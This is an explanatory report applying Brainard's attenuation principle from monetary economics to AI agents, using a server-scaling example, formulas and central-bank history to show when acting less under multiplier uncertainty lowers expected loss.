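# Brainard attenuation for AI agents: acting less when the strength of one's actions is uncertain

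## The question and the ideas it needs

Brainard attenuation is a rule from economics that people should usually do less when they are unsure how strongly their actions will work. William Brainard, an American economist, published the argument in 1967 with government policy in mind. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, can face the same uncertainty.

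An agent runs the servers behind a website, and their load is 10 percentage points above the operator's target. Each server the agent adds lowers the load by 2 points on average, but in this system the true figure may be 1 or 3, and the agent has no reason to think either is more likely. The figure is the same for every server added, so adding more does not average out the uncertainty. If the agent knew the figure was 2, it should add 5 servers. Should it still add 5 when the figure may be 1 or 3, or should it add fewer?

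Economists have terms for the parts of this kind of problem. The *instrument* is the quantity the decision-maker sets, here the number of servers added. The *target* is the desired outcome, and the *gap* is how far the outcome would be from the target if the decision-maker did nothing, here 10. The *multiplier* is the change in the outcome that one unit of the instrument produces, here with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. For a central bank, the instrument is usually a short-term interest rate, the target is a rate of inflation, and the multiplier is how much a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation.

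The argument also needs a measure of how bad a miss is. The usual choice is *quadratic loss*, the square of the remaining gap. A miss of 4 then gives a loss of 16, four times the loss from a miss of 2, and overshooting is as bad as falling short by the same amount (for the website, too low a load means paying for idle machines). Other measures are possible. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, call quadratic loss a tractable benchmark and adopt it largely because it yields exact formulas. Brainard's whole argument depends on another of its properties, which Nicoletta Batini, Ben Martin and Chris Salmon of the Bank of England explained in *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999). The average squared miss equals the square of the average miss plus the variance of the outcome, which is its average squared distance from its own mean. A decision-maker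 with quadratic loss therefore wants outcomes to be both right on average and predictable.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Additive uncertainty* concerns outside influences whose effect on the outcome does not depend on the action. For example, website traffic may rise or fall tomorrow and push the load 3 points up or down, however many servers the agent has added. *Multiplicative uncertainty* concerns the multiplier itself, so larger actions have more uncertain results. The table gives the expected loss for several choices, first with additive uncertainty alone and then with multiplicative uncertainty alone. Each entry is the variance plus the square of the average miss.

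| Servers added | Multiplier certainly 2; outside influence of 3 points up or down | Multiplier 1 or 3; no outside influence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 16 + 9 = 25 |
| 4 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 25 = 25 |
| 6 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 36 = 40 |

In the middle column the variance is 9 in every row. The agent cannot change it, so the best it can do is bring the average miss to zero. That takes 5 servers, the same number it would choose if tomorrow's traffic were certain to be as expected. This is an instance of *certainty equivalence*, a result that goes back to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) gives its conditions: a linear model, a quadratic loss and additive disturbances. Where all three hold, the best decision under uncertainty is the one that would be best if every unknown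 equalled its expected value. That choice is called the *certainty-equivalent action*. The result also holds with multiple instruments and targets. In *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026) allow any number of each and find that noise in the outcomes adds a constant to the expected loss, which does not affect the comparison between policies, provided the noise is independent of the data from which the policymaker estimates the effects.

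Certainty equivalence often still holds when the agent is unsure how large the gap is. Suppose its load monitor is imprecise, and a reading of 10 could mean anything from 7 to 13. If the error behaves like another additive disturbance, the agent should act on its best estimate of the gap and take the full 5 units, as it would with an exact reading. The Bank of England economists credit this point to Gregory Chow, but add that when different disturbances call for different responses, a bad measurement can hide which one occurred, and a weaker response may then be right.

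The variance in the right-hand column grows with the square of the action, from 9 with three servers to 36 with six. Adding 5 servers gives the right reduction on average, but the load falls by either 5 points or 15, so the result always misses by 5. Adding 4 leaves an average shortfall of 2 points but narrows the spread, and the expected loss drops from 25 to 20. This is the lowest expected loss possible, according to a formula that weighs the mean of the multiplier against its variance. *Attenuation* means taking a smaller action than the certainty-equivalent one because the multiplier is uncertain.

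### From Fisher to the central banks

The rule predates Brainard. Montiel Olea and colleagues trace it to Walter D. Fisher's 1962 paper on statistical decision theory, *Estimation in the Linear Decision Model*. Fisher showed that, with a linear model and a quadratic measure of welfare, the estimates of a policy's effects that lead to the best decisions differ from the estimates that statisticians ordinarily report. Someone who wants to control inflation should therefore use a different estimate from someone who wants to predict it. Statisticians often credit the rule to Arnold Zellner, who covered it in a 1971 textbook.

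The version that economists remember is Brainard (1967), *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, published in the *American Economic Review*. Brainard assumed a policymaker who knows only the probability distribution of the multiplier, not its actual value, and compared the best policy in that case with the best policy under certainty. In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* (2024), Philip Jefferson, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve, recalls that economists in the 1960s were borrowing methods of optimal control from engineering and hoped to use them to smooth out the business cycle. Milton Friedman thought policymakers knew too little for that and wanted a fixed rule for the growth of money, with no direct response to the state of the economy. Brainard's approach was less drastic. Jefferson describes it as first working out the best policy for a world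 without uncertainty, then adjusting that policy for the particular uncertainty at hand. Brainard's paper already included cases in which uncertainty calls for a stronger response.

For about thirty years the result stayed mostly in the academic literature. It reached central bankers through Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice chair of the Federal Reserve in the 1990s and then wrote a book about the experience. Blinder reported that Brainard's result was "never far from my mind" in that office, and defended a little stodginess at a central bank as entirely appropriate. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) also credits him with the present reading of the result as a reason for doing less. Blinder spoke of conservatism. Dupraz and colleagues prefer "attenuation", which is sensible because the word describes what happens to the size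 of a response without praising or blaming it.

Central bankers have cited the principle ever since. In 2023 slides with the same title, Dupraz and colleagues list Ben Bernanke, Mark Carney, Peter Praet, François Villeroy de Galhau and Isabel Schnabel among them. As the Banque de France explains the principle, a central bank facing a burst of inflation should raise interest rates by less than the full amount and accept inflation slightly above target, because the full amount might turn out to be far too much.

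The best-known phrasing of this idea comes from Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (2018), he advised someone unsure of a medicine's potency to "start with a somewhat smaller dose," but immediately added that this is not a universal truth. The comparison is a good one because potency acts as a multiplier on the dose.

A second famous phrase fits the theory less well. At the European Central Bank's March 2019 press conference (Draghi and de Guindos, 2019, *Press Conference*), a journalist asked why the bank had eased policy that day instead of waiting, given so much uncertainty. Mario Draghi, the bank's president, replied that uncertainty is no reason to stay put, though one should temper what one does, and that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps." He was talking about a worsening and unpredictable outlook for the European economy,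 not about the strength of the bank's instruments, though economists often quote the line as a plain statement of Brainard's principle. Uncertainty about the outlook is mostly additive, and by Simon's and Theil's result, additive uncertainty alone does not justify smaller steps. It is easy to confuse uncertainty about the outlook with uncertainty about the strength of one's actions, and an AI agent that shrank its actions whenever anything was uncertain would be making that mistake.

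### Why the question arises for an AI agent

In this report, an AI agent is a model that acts repeatedly through tools and sees the results. A tool is software the model can call to run a command, change a setting, send a message or place an order. The model chooses an action, the tool carries it out, and the model receives the result as new input. The model then chooses again, and this continues until the task is finished or someone stops it.

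A model that only answers questions can express doubt in words, and the reader decides what to do about it. An agent, however, can write that it is unsure how much a server will help and still add the 5 servers it would have added if it were sure. Its doubt affects the outcome only if it changes how many servers the agent adds.

Agents also have reason to doubt their estimates of how strong their actions are. A central bank has decades of data about one economy, and its staff still argue about the multiplier. An agent may be working in a system that is new to it, where the same command has a stronger or weaker effect than it had in the last one. For example, an extra server helps a great deal when processing power is short, but hardly at all when every request is waiting on the same slow database. The obvious calculation ignores this uncertainty and divides the gap of 10 by the estimate of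 2 to get 5 units. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that inserting an estimate into a policy formula as though it were exact is ubiquitous in applied economics.

The agent also has some advantages over a central bank. It often sees the result of an action within minutes rather than many months, and it can usually act again. But many agent actions have no obvious size to reduce. An agent can add 4 servers instead of 5, but sending an email is usually all or nothing.

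### Doing less, going slowly and not acting

Three kinds of restraint are easy to confuse. For the gap of 10, an agent that attenuates adds 4 servers instead of 5. An agent that practises *gradualism* adds all 5 but spreads them out, perhaps one an hour. An agent that abstains adds none, and either refuses the task or hands the decision to a person.

Central bankers often mix the first two ideas, size and pace. Powell's advice to "start with" a smaller dose hints at a larger one later, and Draghi's image of steps describes pace as much as size. In the speech *Elevated Economic Uncertainty*, Jefferson (2023) observed that people often cite Brainard as the foundation for gradualism, and in the same sentence summed up the principle as advice to work out the best response "and then do less", which concerns size.

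The confusion is understandable because attenuation can produce gradualism. The Bank of England economists point out that a central bank that offsets only part of a shock today has to respond to the remainder in the next period, and so on. Each response is attenuated, and the series looks gradual. Depending on how long the shock lasts, the total may even be larger than a single full response. Learning can have a similar effect. In the model in Sack's *Uncertainty, Learning, and Gradual Monetary Policy* (1998), the central bank knows least about the effects of interest rates far from the current one, so it moves in stages and observes the results.

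Some reasons for going slowly, however, have nothing to do with uncertainty. Michael Woodford showed that a central bank that can commit itself in advance should change interest rates slowly even if it knows every multiplier. Others defend smooth interest rates because sudden changes hurt banks. Dupraz and colleagues point out that Woodford's argument gives no reason to hold back more when uncertainty is higher. A practical way to distinguish attenuation from this kind of slowness is therefore to see what happens when the uncertainty is removed. If the agent learned that each server takes off exactly 2 points, attenuation would vanish and the agent would add 5 servers, while a habit of adding one server an hour would continue.

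Abstention is further from Brainard than either. Williams (2013) wrote in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* that "uncertainty does not imply inaction," and found that the best response to a shock remains strong even with considerable doubt about the effects of policy. In the running example, the multiplier could be three times as large in one case as in the other, yet the best action is still four-fifths of the full one. Adding no servers leaves the whole gap of 10 and a loss of 100, compared with a loss of 20 for adding 4. As long as an action helps on average, no finite amount of doubt about its strength reduces the best quantity to zero.

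Officials also blur this distinction. In the late 1990s Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, repeatedly persuaded colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising interest rates. This turned out well, since inflation fell. In a 2024 speech, Jefferson presented this waiting as an example of Brainard's logic. But Greenspan was delaying a decision until he had better evidence, and the doubt was mainly about how fast the economy could grow without inflation, not about what a rate increase would do.

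For an agent, too, refusing and asking address different questions from the one Brainard posed. Refusal concerns whether the agent should do the task at all, and the reason may be that the task is harmful or that the agent lacks permission, neither of which depends on a multiplier. Asking the operator may provide knowledge the agent lacks, such as that the last server reduced the load by 3 points, but it causes a delay. Doing nothing during that delay is also a choice with consequences. As Montiel Olea and colleagues note, it normally means leaving the instrument at its current setting rather than setting it to zero. An agent that stops to ask therefore keeps the existing servers running, and the load stays 10 points too high until somebody replies.

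## The attenuation formula, step by step

Adding four servers to the overloaded website is better than adding five because the fifth increases the variance more than it reduces the average miss. A short derivation gives the best action for any gap and any multiplier.

Let g be the gap, a the action, b the mean of the multiplier and s its standard deviation, so that s² is its variance. On average the action closes ba of the gap and leaves a miss of g − ba. The variance of the result is s²a², because doubling the action doubles every deviation from the average, and variance is measured in squares. Under quadratic loss the two parts add up:

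expected loss = (g − ba)² + s²a²

*Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) sets out Brainard's model in nearly this form. The policymaker has a single target and sees the gap before acting. Barlevy also includes an independent outside shock, which doesn't change the best action.

Now suppose the agent makes its action slightly larger. The squared average miss falls at the rate 2b(g − ba), and the variance rises at the rate 2s²a. The agent should keep going until the two rates are equal, which happens at

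a = bg / (b² + s²)

Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, describes this as the point where the marginal benefit of reducing the bias equals the marginal cost of the added variance. For the website, b is 2, s is 1 and g is 10, so the formula gives 20/5, or 4 servers. At 4 servers, the marginal benefit and marginal cost are both 8. At 5 servers, the load is on target on average, so the marginal benefit is zero, while the marginal cost is 10. At zero servers, the marginal benefit is 40 and the marginal cost is zero, which is why some action is always worthwhile in this model.

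Working through the two possible outcomes gives the same answer. Four servers lower the load by either 4 points or 12, leaving it 6 points too high or 2 points too low. The losses are 36 and 4, which average 20. Five servers give a loss of 25 either way. Attenuation makes the outcome worse if the servers turn out to be weak and much better if they turn out to be strong.

The strong case counts for more because one server too many shifts the load by 3 points there and by only 1 point in the weak case, and squaring makes the penalty nine times as large. An agent that knew the multiplier was 1 would add 10 servers, and one that knew it was 3 would add 3⅓. The simple average of those numbers is 6⅔, which is more than 5, but giving the strong case nine times the weight brings the average to exactly 4.

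### The signal-to-noise ratio

When s is zero the formula reduces to g/b, the certainty-equivalent action. When s is positive, the best action is a fixed share of g/b, and that share depends only on the *signal-to-noise ratio*, t, which is the mean of the multiplier divided by its standard deviation:

a = (g/b) × 1/(1 + 1/t²)

Williams uses this form. The share is 50% when t is 1, 80% when t is 2, as for the website, and 90% when t is 3. Williams estimated t at about 2.2 for the effect of interest rates on US output, using annual data from 1960 to 2012, which implies a response 83% as large as under certainty. Typical published estimates are nearer 3. For the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, a much less familiar instrument, Williams took a figure of about 1 from other research, so the best response was only half the certainty-equivalent one. (These figures treat the precision of a statistical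 estimate as a measure of what the central bank knows, which raises problems of its own.)

The share does not depend on the size of the gap. With a gap of 20, the agent should add 8 servers instead of 10. With a gap of 5, it should add 2 instead of 2.5, assuming it can rent half a server. An agent that ignored small gaps, or cut its response by a larger share when the gap was large, would not be following this rule.

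The same share is also the fraction of the gap the agent closes on average. At t = 2 it closes 8 points out of 10 and expects to leave the load 2 points too high. A forecast that falls short of the target is therefore not enough to show that the decision was wrong, because an agent or central bank that attenuates correctly will produce such forecasts. Williams made a similar point in defence of the Federal Reserve, whose critics had concluded that policy was too weak because forecasts showed inflation below target and unemployment too high for years to come.

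Some actions reach their target through two uncertain steps. In Williams's model, the interest rate affects output, which then affects inflation. If the central bank cares only about inflation and the two steps are independent, it should scale its certainty-equivalent response to an inflation shock by the product of the two steps' shares. Two steps that each have t = 2 would leave 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of that response. In Williams's estimates the second step is fairly well known, so including it lowers the share only from 83% to 78%. This difference nearly disappears once the central bank also puts some weight on keeping output steady.

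### What attenuation saves

Substituting each action into the expected loss shows how much the rule reduces it. The certainty-equivalent action closes the gap on average, so its expected loss is the variance of its effect, s²g²/b², which equals g²/t². The attenuated action has an expected loss of g²/(1 + t²). Doing nothing has an expected loss of g², which is 100 for a gap of 10.

| t | Share of the certainty-equivalent action | Loss from the certainty-equivalent action | Loss from the attenuated action |
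|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 400 | 80 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 90% | 11.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 96% | 4 | 3.8 |

At t = 1 the certainty-equivalent action is no better than doing nothing, and at lower t it is worse. At t = 0.5, an agent that ignored its uncertainty would have four times the expected loss of one that left the servers alone. The attenuated action is always better than doing nothing, but at t = 0.5 it reduces the expected loss by only a fifth.

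The threshold is at 1 because the expected loss rises equally on either side of the best action. For the website, the expected loss is 20 + 5(a − 4)², so 3 servers and 5 servers both give 25, and 0 servers and 8 servers both give 100. Any action between zero and twice the best one is better than doing nothing. When t is below 1, the certainty-equivalent action is more than twice the best one, so it is worse than doing nothing.

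Attenuation hardly matters at the bottom of the table, where an agent whose tools have a t of 5 saves about 4% of an already small loss. Small errors in the share also add little to the expected loss. Adding 3.5 or 4.5 servers instead of 4 raises it from 20 to 21.25. The rule matters most for unfamiliar tools, where the multiplier could easily be a small fraction of its average or several times larger.

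Attenuation can also increase the expected loss if the agent overstates its uncertainty. Suppose it adds 4 servers because it believes s is 1. If the true s is lower, four servers are still better than five as long as s is above two-thirds. Williams found something similar in simulations of the US economy, where the certainty-equivalent policy did better only if the true uncertainty was less than 60% of the estimate. At the estimated uncertainty, the expected loss over 2013–2022 was 25.4 under the certainty-equivalent policy and 14.8 under the best one. This is a much larger proportional reduction than for the website, mainly because interest rates were already at zero and the certainty-equivalent policy relied heavily on bond purchases.

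### When the multiplier and outside shocks are related

The formula assumes that the strength of the action is independent of the other influences on the outcome. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* states Brainard's result with this assumption and calls the result's scope narrow. Without independence, the best action can be smaller or larger than the one the basic formula gives.

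The signs need care here. Count an outside shock as positive when it widens the gap, and count the multiplier's error as positive when the action turns out stronger than average. Let c be the covariance between them, a measure of how far they move together. A positive c means that the action tends to be strong when the agent needs it most. The expected loss then gains the term −2ca, plus a constant for the variance of the shock, and the best action becomes

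a = (bg + c) / (b² + s²)

For the website, c would be positive if surges in traffic came mostly from requests that need a lot of processing, since extra servers handle those well. It would be negative if surges came mostly from requests that wait on the slow database, because extra servers would then help least when the load was highest.

With c = 5 the formula gives 25/5 = 5 servers, so there is no attenuation. In the simplest case with this covariance, a shock of 5 points widens the gap to 15 when the multiplier is 3 and narrows it to 5 when the multiplier is 1. Five servers then close the gap in both cases, and the loss is zero. Four servers would leave a gap of 3 points or 1 point, with an average loss of 5.

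With c = 10 the best action is 6 servers, more than the agent would add under certainty. If the shock is 10 points and again matches the multiplier perfectly, the gap is 20 when the servers are strong and zero when they are weak. Six servers miss by 2 points in the first case and 6 in the second, for an average loss of 20. Five servers would miss by 5 in both, for a loss of 25.

These examples need large shocks. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so with s = 1, a covariance of 10 requires a shock with a standard deviation of at least 10, as large as the gap. A traffic shock of 3 points up or down could produce a c of at most 3, and a best action of 4.6 servers. In general, the best action exceeds the certainty-equivalent one only if c is greater than s²g/b, which is 5 for the website. To justify acting at full strength by correlation, an agent would therefore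 need evidence that the correlation is strong and the shocks are large.

A negative covariance strengthens attenuation. The agent should add 3 servers when c = −5 and none when c = −20. Uncertainty about the multiplier alone could never justify adding none.

The correlation term also does not shrink with the gap. If the agent expected no gap but c were 5, it should still add one server, because that server would help a lot if the load rose and do little harm if it fell. Martin notes that a central bank may similarly have reason to keep interest rates away from their neutral level even when it expects inflation to be on target.

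Martin works through a different correlation, between how strongly interest rates work and how persistent inflation is, meaning how much of today's inflation carries over into the next period. If inflation lasts longest when interest rates work best, a strong response acts as insurance. Martin credits Brainard with comparing this to hedging, in which an investor offsets one risk with another. This kind of correlation changes the proportion of the gap that the central bank should offset, instead of adding a fixed amount to its action.

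Such helpful correlations have to be established from data, and Martin thought relying on them would be an optimistic way to control an economy. Sack's work on the United States and a Bank of England study of Britain found little or no sign that parameter uncertainty justified a more active policy, but an Australian study by Shuetrim and Thompson found that it did.

### Several instruments

When the agent knows exactly how strong its actions are, a second instrument adds nothing if there is only one target. Suppose the agent could also lower the load by storing ready-made copies of popular pages, and each unit of storage was certain to take off 2 points. It could then use 5 units of servers, 5 units of storage or any mixture that added up to 5. Brainard found that when the effects are uncertain, the best policy generally uses all the available instruments, even for a single target. Kitagawa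 and Martinalli recount that Zellner later extended the analysis to models with several instruments.

Suppose that storage, like the servers, has a multiplier with mean 2 and variance 1, and that the two multipliers are independent. If the agent uses x units of each, the expected loss is (10 − 4x)² + 2x². Using 2.22 units of each minimizes this loss, cutting it from 20 to 11.1. The loss falls because half the time one instrument is weak and the other strong, which leaves the load only 1.1 points from the target.

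The agent now uses less of each instrument but more in total, 4.44 units instead of 4, and closes 89% of the gap on average instead of 80%. When instruments are independent, their values of t² add up, and the loss is g² divided by 1 plus their sum, which here is 100/(1 + 4 + 4), or about 11.1. A third similar instrument would reduce the loss to 7.7. An agent with many independent ways of affecting an outcome can therefore close nearly the whole gap, even though it uses each one cautiously.

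A noisier instrument is still worth using. If storage had a variance of 4 instead of 1, its t would be 1, and the agent should use 3.33 units of servers and 0.83 of storage. The loss would be 16.7, lower than the 20 the agent could achieve with servers alone.

These results assume that the strengths of the two instruments vary independently. If storage had a strong effect exactly when servers had a weak one, as might happen when the bottleneck is sometimes the processors and sometimes the database, 2.5 units of each would always take off exactly 10 points. If both effects were strong or weak together, adding the second instrument would leave the loss at 20.

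Williams reached a very different conclusion from Brainard about using a second instrument. In Williams's model, a central bank can cut its interest rate or buy bonds, and both affect output through the same channel. A bond purchase is equivalent to a rate cut of uncertain size, and a rate cut already has an uncertain effect on output, so purchases carry all the uncertainty of the interest rate plus some of their own. The central bank should therefore not buy bonds until its interest rate reaches zero. It should then use purchases to replace the part of the rate cut it cannot make, scaled down for the extra uncertainty.

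The website example has a close equivalent if the agent can also rent servers from an unfamiliar supplier. Each of these does the work of either half a usual server or one and a half, with equal probability, so on average they are as good as the usual ones. But if the database is the bottleneck, both kinds will have a weak effect, so renting some of each does not reduce that risk. For any given total, replacing a usual server with an unfamiliar one leaves the shared uncertainty unchanged and adds uncertainty about the new server itself, so the agent should add 4 servers, all of the usual kind.

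If only 3 usual servers are available, the agent is one short of the best number. Relative to the usual kind, the unfamiliar kind has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its t is 2 and the agent should rent 0.8 of an unfamiliar server. The expected loss is then 21, compared with 25 if the agent stopped at 3 servers and 20 if it had a fourth usual one.

The result follows from the assumption of a shared channel, so Williams overgeneralized in presenting it as a lesson for all policy with several instruments. The lesson was to use the least uncertain instrument first and turn to the others only when it runs out. An agent choosing among its tools needs to know how uncertain each one is and whether the same hidden fact, such as a slow database, would weaken them all.

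## Acting on estimated effects: how much to scale down

So far the agent has known the mean and standard deviation of its multiplier, but usually it has to estimate them. Suppose it adds one server as a test and sees the load fall by 2 points. Ordinary swings in traffic add an error to this measurement, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Call the measured effect X and the standard deviation of its error σ.

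The *plug-in rule* treats X as exact and divides the gap by it, so a = g/X. The *cautious rule* allows for the error:

a = gX / (X² + σ²)

This is the attenuation formula with X in place of the multiplier's mean and σ in place of its standard deviation. The substitution is correct if the agent initially treated every value of the multiplier as equally likely and its measurement errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With X = 2 and σ = 1, the plug-in rule adds 5 servers and the cautious rule adds 4, as before.

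X depends on luck, because the same test might have given 0.5 or 3 on another day. A fair comparison of the two rules therefore has to cover all the measurements the agent could have obtained. The table does this for a system in which each server really takes off 2 points, the gap is 10, and doing nothing gives a loss of 100.

| Measured effect X | Servers, plug-in rule | Loss | Servers, cautious rule | Loss |
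|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 36,100 | 1 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 900 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 25 | 2.4 | 28 |

### Why the plug-in rule explodes

The rules give nearly the same action for large estimates. When the estimate is close to zero, the plug-in rule divides by a tiny number and produces an enormous action, which the σ² in the cautious rule's denominator prevents. The cautious action is largest when X equals σ, where it reaches g/(2σ), or 5 servers. Below that point, a smaller estimate leads to a smaller action. This makes sense because a measured effect of 0.1 with a typical error of 1 is very little evidence that servers have any effect.

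The cautious rule therefore cuts different plug-in actions by different proportions. In the top row it adds 1 server, whereas an agent that cut every plug-in action by a fifth would add 80.

Montiel Olea and colleagues show that with one target and normally distributed errors, the plug-in rule's expected loss is infinite for any multiplier other than zero, however small σ is. The table suggests why. When the true multiplier is 2, the estimate lands within 0.1 of zero about 1% of the time, and the loss is then at least 36,000. The estimate lands within 0.01 of zero only a tenth as often, but the loss is then at least about 4 million, roughly a hundred times as large. Each tenfold step closer to zero adds more to the expected loss than the step before, so the total grows without limit.

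This infinity matters little in practice when the estimate is precise. If σ were 0.2, the true multiplier would be ten standard deviations from zero, and the agent would practically never see a measurement near zero. The number of servers it can rent is also limited. A more useful measure of the danger is how often a rule does worse than doing nothing. In the example, the plug-in rule does so whenever X is below 1, which happens 16% of the time. It then either adds more than 10 servers and overshoots by more than the original gap, or removes servers if X is negative. The cautious rule does worse than doing nothing only when X is negative, which happens 2% of the time. If the true multiplier were only as large as σ, the plug-in rule would do worse than doing nothing 31% of the time.

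Scaling an action down can't turn a helpful action into a harmful one, since any action between zero and twice the best one beats doing nothing. With one instrument, the cautious rule is for this reason never more likely than the plug-in rule to make things worse. With one target there is a stronger guarantee, which Montiel Olea and colleagues credit to a 1983 paper by Berliner: whatever the true multiplier, the cautious rule's expected loss is never above that of doing nothing. For the website it is about 14, against 100. (This averages over measurements with the multiplier fixed at 2. The loss of 20 in the earlier sections averaged over multipliers of 1 and 3.)

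### Several targets and the case for doing nothing

Most policies affect more than one thing that matters. A central bank cares about inflation and unemployment in each of the coming quarters, so even inflation alone gives it several targets, one for each quarter. A tax on one good also has several targets if several groups buy the good, because the groups that respond most may not be the ones that consume too much.

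Suppose the website's database is also 10 points above its target load, and the agent adds up the two squared gaps. If each new server took 2 points off both loads, 5 servers would close both gaps. But extra web servers can also send the database more queries. If each one takes 2 points off the website's load and puts 2 points on the database's, the loss is

(10 − 2a)² + (10 + 2a)² = 200 + 8a²

and the best number of servers is zero. The instrument is useless here even though it has a strong effect on both targets, because whatever it gains on one it loses, and a little more, on the other. A central bank can come close to this position when inflation and unemployment are both too high, since a higher interest rate tends to lower the first and raise the second.

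An agent that knew the effects were 2 and −2 would leave the servers alone, but this agent has only estimates. If it measures 3 and −1, servers seem to do more good than harm, and the plug-in rule adds 2 of them. The cautious rule, whose denominator is now the sum of the squared estimates and the two error variances, adds 1.7. The loss rises from 200 to 232 under the plug-in rule and to 222 under the cautious one. If the agent instead measures 1 and −3, each rule removes as many servers as it added before and raises the loss by the same amount. Any rule that responds to the data will sometimes act in this situation, and any action raises the loss.

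Doing nothing, by contrast, gives a loss of 200 whatever the effects are. It is therefore the best choice by the worst-case criterion, which selects the rule with the smallest maximum expected loss. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, it is the only rule that meets this criterion when there are two or more targets. They describe the result as an extreme form of Brainard's principle.

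The criterion may seem unfair because it counts losses that nobody could have avoided. A common remedy is to judge rules by *regret*, the loss beyond what an agent that knew the true effects would have suffered. With one instrument, this removes the proof against acting, though it may not be enough to justify acting. With two or more instruments and two or more targets, doing nothing is again the only best rule, because two instruments may have almost identical effects. A huge increase in one and a huge cut in the other could then use the small difference between their effects to hit every target. But the data can't distinguish this case from a very similar one in which the same actions would be disastrous.

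Montiel Olea and colleagues still recommend the cautious rule over inaction, because even in the worst case it does only slightly worse than doing nothing. In a two-target example like the one above, with independent errors of equal size, its expected loss is at most 8.7% higher than that of doing nothing, or about 217 instead of 200. For one instrument, with any number of targets and any correlation among the errors, the largest increase found in a numerical search from a million starting points is 10.4%, and the proven upper bound is 16.9%. The worst case occurs when the instrument is nearly useless, with effects less than twice the size of the noise. When the instrument suits the targets and the estimates are good, the rule can reduce the agent's loss to almost zero.

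The guarantee weakens as instruments are added, and the proven limit for two is 87%. The plug-in rule has no comparable limit. With one instrument and three or more targets, its expected loss is finite because an enormous action would require every estimate to be near zero at once. But this is much more likely when the errors are closely correlated, and some patterns of correlation can make the expected loss arbitrarily large.

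The case for doing nothing assumes the agent has no idea how the effects are related. It fails only if the agent can rule out in advance effects close to the useless combination, and Montiel Olea and colleagues think economists rarely know enough to do that. An agent running a website may know enough. For example, it might see from the code that most requests never reach the database, so a new server couldn't add as much load there as it removes elsewhere.

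### Why bias does more harm than variance

The cautious rule corrects for σ, the scatter the agent would see across repeated measurements, but not for *bias*, a tendency to err in the same direction every time. Bias arises easily. For example, if an operator has always added servers when traffic surged, more servers will appear alongside higher load in the logs, and a naive estimate from them will understate the effect of adding servers or even get its sign wrong. A longer log makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias.

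Suppose each server in this system really takes off 3 points. From the records of thousands of other websites, the agent could get a very precise estimate of 1, which is wrong here. The cautious rule finds almost no noise to correct for and adds nearly 10 servers. The load falls by 30 points instead of 10, and the loss is 400, four times the loss from doing nothing. If the agent relied instead on one rough test of its own system, with σ = 1 and no bias, the cautious rule could never add more than 5 servers. It would overshoot by 5 points at most, for a loss of 25. (There is a chance of about 1 in 700 that the test has the wrong sign and the agent removes servers.)

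Mean squared error, the usual measure of an estimate's quality, understates this danger. It adds the variance to the square of the bias, so a bias of 0.1 contributes only 0.01, which is tiny compared with a variance of 1. But for an agent that uses the cautious rule with one instrument and several targets, Montiel Olea and colleagues find that the worst-case loss rises in proportion to the bias itself, so small biases matter. The amount of variance doesn't affect the worst case, because doubling σ poses the same problem as halving every effect, and the worst case already covers effects of every size.

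Even with one target, the cautious rule is guaranteed to do no worse than doing nothing only if the estimates are unbiased. If the true multiplier is −0.1 and the bias is +0.2, the estimates average +0.1, and the agent tends to act in the wrong direction. If any bias is possible, however small, doing nothing is the only rule that is best in the worst case. But an agent concerned with ordinary performance still gains from lower variance, which lets it act more decisively.

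Economists face this choice when they estimate how an economy responds to interest rates. One method, a *vector autoregression*, fits a set of equations that predict each variable from recent values of all the variables, then runs the equations forward to estimate later effects. When researchers include only a few past values, as they usually do, the estimates are precise but may be biased. *Local projections* use a separate regression for each horizon, which gives less biased but noisier estimates. Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf found in an earlier comparison that vector autoregressions usually have lower mean squared error, but Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer local projections for setting policy.

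The history of estimating the Phillips curve gives some reason to worry about bias. The curve relates inflation to unemployment or to spare capacity in the economy, and its slope is part of the multiplier on interest rates. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, each generation of economists estimated that slope under assumptions that the next generation relaxed, exposing a bias. For example, the better a central bank stabilizes inflation, the flatter the curve looks in the data, which resembles the bias in the operator's logs. The standard errors published with the earlier estimates did not account for these biases.

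### What the correction is worth for interest rates

Montiel Olea and colleagues tried both rules on US monetary policy. The 40 targets were inflation and unemployment in the current quarter and each of the next 19. The only instrument was a one-off surprise change in the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They estimated its effects by local projections on data from 1991 to 2019, and computed the best one-off change for each of 90 sets of forecasts from 1980 to 2022.

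With one instrument, the cautious rule multiplies the plug-in action by a single factor. This factor is the sum of the squared estimated effects over all 40 targets, divided by that sum plus the 40 error variances. It was 0.706, so the rule cut every recommended change by 29%. The rule would make the same cut for a single effect with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.5.

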